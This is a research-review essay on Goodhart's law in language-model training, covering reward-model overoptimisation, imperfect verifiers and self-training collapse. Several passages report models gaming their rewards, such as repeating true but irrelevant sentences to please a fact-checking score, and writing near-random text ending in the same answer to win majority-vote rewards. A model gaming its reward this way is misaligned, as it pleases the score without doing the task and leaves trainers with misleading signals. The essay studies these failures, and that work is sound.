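Goodhart's law holds that a measure becomes less reliable once people use it as a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four forms. Two of them, regressional and extremal, require only selection on an imperfect score. The third involves interventions that change how the measure relates to the goal, and the fourth involves people who game the measure.

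In regressional Goodhart, selecting for a high score also selects for luck. Suppose a text's score is M = G + X, where G is its usefulness and X is independent noise with an average of zero, and both follow normal distributions. The best prediction of G from M is then a straight line with slope Cov(G, M)/Var(M). Because the noise is independent of G, the covariance is just Var(G), and so

expected G = average G + (M − average M) · Var(G) / ( Var(G) + Var(X) )

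If the noise has four times the variance of usefulness, the slope is 1/5, so a text that scores five units above average should be only one unit more useful than average. A higher score still predicts a more useful text, so this form of Goodhart's law alone can't make accuracy fall as the score rises.

In extremal Goodhart, selection reaches texts so unusual that the old relation no longer holds. In this invented example, a story's benefit in percentage points is 10s(1 − s), where s is its similarity to the question. An unrelated story (s = 0) doesn't help, and neither does a copy of the question (s = 1). A researcher who checks stories with similarities of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4 finds a correlation of 0.98 between similarity and benefit, then trains for three rounds:

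| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Benefit at that similarity | 2.1 | 2.5 | 2.1 | 0.9 |

The score keeps improving, but after round 1 the stories get worse, and by round 3 they are less useful than they were at the start.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) proved in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the harm from selection also depends on the tail of the score's error distribution, meaning how common very large errors are. They call Goodhart's law weak when further optimisation is useless for the true goal, and strong when it is harmful. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) extends this approach without assuming that errors are independent of the goal.

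Suppose that one text in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the score and outscores every ordinary text. The highest-scoring text will be one of these about 10% of the time in a search of 100 texts, and almost always in a search of 10,000. A flaw that hardly affects the correlation between score and accuracy can therefore determine which text a large search selects.

### Overfitting or a failing score

Bian and colleagues attribute the later drop in accuracy to overfitting on the training datasets. That explanation fits round 2, when accuracy rose on those datasets and fell on the others. It fits round 3 less well, because accuracy fell 1.1 points on the training datasets and only 0.1 on the others. The model might instead have overfitted to the individual training questions, which would lower accuracy on new questions from any dataset.

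Another possibility is that the total score kept improving after it had stopped tracking accuracy. The score rose on test questions, which supports this explanation because it shows that the model learned something general about what the score rewards. This evidence would be weak even if the accuracy changes were clearly real, and those changes may be due to chance. This explanation also overlaps with overfitting, because a model that overfits does well on a proxy, its training questions, at the expense of the real goal.

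An experiment could separate them by changing the training questions and the selection method independently:

| Training questions | Stories kept | Accuracy if the cause is overfitting | Accuracy if the score has failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same in every round | Top-scored half | Falls | Falls |
| Same in every round | Random half | Falls | Doesn't fall |
| New in every round | Top-scored half | Doesn't fall | Falls |

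Each version would need several training runs because the changes are so small. The original Vicuna should answer the questions throughout, so that a decline in the trained model's answering ability isn't mistaken for worse stories. Researchers could also measure, in each round, whether higher-scored stories about the same question still lead to more correct answers. If the score has failed, the correlation between score and accuracy should shrink towards zero.

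### Rewards that models learned to exploit

A score failed more visibly when Ramnath and colleagues tried to make rationales for StrategyQA more factual. A fact-checking program worked well but was too slow because it needed a web request for every rationale. They instead asked Flan-T5-XXL, a large language model, whether each rationale was factually correct, and used its probability of "yes" as the score.

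The trained model began to repeat itself. When asked whether a snow leopard can swim, it wrote twice that the snow leopard is a cat. Repeating this true statement adds no risk of error, but it doesn't help answer the question. When training also rewarded varied wording, the model wrote incomplete rationales instead. For example, it answered a question about hypothermia on Venus by defining hypothermia without mentioning Venus.

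Each rationale scores well on what the researchers rewarded. Adding the diversity score ruled out only one way of writing true but irrelevant statements. The evidence consists of examples rather than rates, and larger models sometimes produced similar repetitions without this training.

An earlier paper, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), measured this pattern systematically in reward models, which predict how much people will like a text. Enough human ratings would have been too expensive to collect, so a large reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of texts instead. The researchers trained smaller reward models on these labels, optimised a language model against the smaller ones, and tracked the scores the large one gave the language model's output.

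The large model's score first rose and then fell. Let d be the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised and original language models, a measure of how different their outputs are. For choosing the best of n texts, the large model's score relative to its starting value was close to

R = d(α − βd)

where α and β depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and is back to its starting value at d = α/β. If α were 1 and β were 0.25, the peak would come at the best of about 150 texts. The researchers fitted the formula to searches of up to 1,000 texts, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data delayed or reduced the harm.

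Because the score fell, regressional Goodhart can't be the whole explanation. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall mainly to extremal Goodhart. They calculated that regularly retraining the reward model on new texts should reduce the fall, but they didn't test this. Bian and colleagues used the same Vera and BERT models in all three rounds, without retraining them on the new stories.

### Training with an imperfect verifier

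More recent work often calls the filter a verifier, which accepts or rejects each output. *Cheap Verifiers, Large Blind Spots* (2026) points out that repeated filtering removes the errors that the verifier can detect and keeps the others. Suppose that of 100 answers, 60 are right, 30 have detectable errors and 10 have undetectable ones. The verifier accepts 70, of which 86% are right. If a model trained on them reproduces this mix, accuracy rises from 60% to 86%. The verifier now misses all of the remaining errors, up from a quarter of them at the start, so it accepts every answer and further rounds change nothing.

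A verifier can also pull a model away from the truth. In *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025) analysed a model that estimates a set of numbers, with a verifier that accepts data close to its own estimate. They proved that if the amount of accepted data keeps growing, the model converges with repeated training to the verifier's estimate, even if that estimate is wrong.

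In an invented example, the true value is 10, the verifier's estimate is 9, and the model's starts at 12. Each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's estimate | 12 | 10.5 | 9.75 | 9.38 | 9.19 |
| Distance from the verifier | 3 | 1.5 | 0.75 | 0.38 | 0.19 |
| Distance from the truth | 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 0.81 |

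The model's output matches the verifier more closely in every round, but after round 2 it moves further from the truth. Vicuna's scores and accuracy followed a similar pattern. In Yi and colleagues' analysis, a stricter verifier brings the model to the same end point sooner, so raising the cut-off doesn't correct a biased score.

Their experiments broadly support this. An image generator that started from 500 real pictures of handwritten digits improved over 40 rounds when the verifier was good, and came close to one trained on 60,000 real pictures. With weaker verifiers, it levelled off early or got worse. A small language model's news summaries also improved and then levelled off over 15 rounds, but there the filter compared each summary with a reference, so it worked more like an answer key than like Vera.

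The collapse can be severe when a model acts as its own verifier. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, had a model write 32 solutions to each maths problem and rewarded those that gave the most common answer. On two sets of training problems, this worked about as well at its peak as training with the correct answers. On a harder set, accuracy on new problems peaked after 400 to 600 steps, then collapsed while the reward jumped. The model had learned to write nearly random text followed by almost the same answer to every problem.

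In *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026), a model calculated that a sugar solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It also answered 0 to a question about a spinning wheel. All its attempts agreed, so it received the full reward.

Shafayat and colleagues recommend stopping training when accuracy peaks on a small set of labelled questions. Changing the voting method can also help. In *Co-rewarding* (2025), performance declined sharply with ordinary majority voting but stayed stable with a method that also used rephrased questions. *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients* (2026) examines whether the errors in a batch of votes have a shared component. Unrelated errors can partly cancel out during training, but a shared error pushes the model in the same direction every time.

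### When repeated training keeps improving

Self-training can keep working when the filter rarely accepts bad examples. In *The Verifier is the Curriculum*, Zhou, Jiang and colleagues (2026) trained a model to write small computer games and kept only those that started without errors. Over three rounds, the share of its games that started rose from 8.8% to 42.2% for types of game absent from the training data.

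Repeating the first round with a lenient check that accepted nearly everything did not improve the model. The training set was the same size, but 54 of its 67 generated games were broken. With the strict check, the same round had raised the share to 13.6%.

A separate experiment on programming problems varied the share of correct solutions among 1,300 training examples. Accuracy rose by 7.4 points when all the examples were correct, 3.6 when half were, and 1.9 when a quarter were. Rejecting three quarters of the correct solutions to each problem did not measurably reduce accuracy, as long as enough remained to fill the training set. Making a quarter of the examples wrong reduced accuracy by about 1.6 points. A strict filter is therefore acceptable if it removes mistakes, but a strict cut-off on Vera's rating isn't guaranteed to remove them.

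*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports a similar success with a model that wrote its own programs and learned to predict their output. The model's accuracy on a new test roughly doubled. An interpreter ran each program to get the correct answer, but commonsense stories have no equivalent check.

*Reliable Self-Improvement Training by Verifying Reasoning, Not Just Answers* (2026) found that filtering maths solutions by their answers alone let through solutions that reached the right answer because two errors cancelled out, and that the bad steps accumulated over rounds of training. Checking the arithmetic in each step kept training stable, although it could remove too many solutions in early rounds.

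The games also show that a score can become less informative while the results improve. Zhou and colleagues had a separate model judge whether the games that started also followed their instructions, and did not use its judgements in training.

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Games that start (%) | 8.8 | 13.6 | 30.9 | 42.2 |
| Games that start and follow the instructions (%) | 5.0 | 7.4 | 12.4 | 14.4 |
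| Share of starting games that follow the instructions (%) | 57 | 54 | 40 | 34 |

The number of good games nearly tripled, but starting without errors became a weaker sign that a game was good. In round 3, the share of games that started rose by 11.3 points, but the share that also followed the instructions rose by only 2.0 points.
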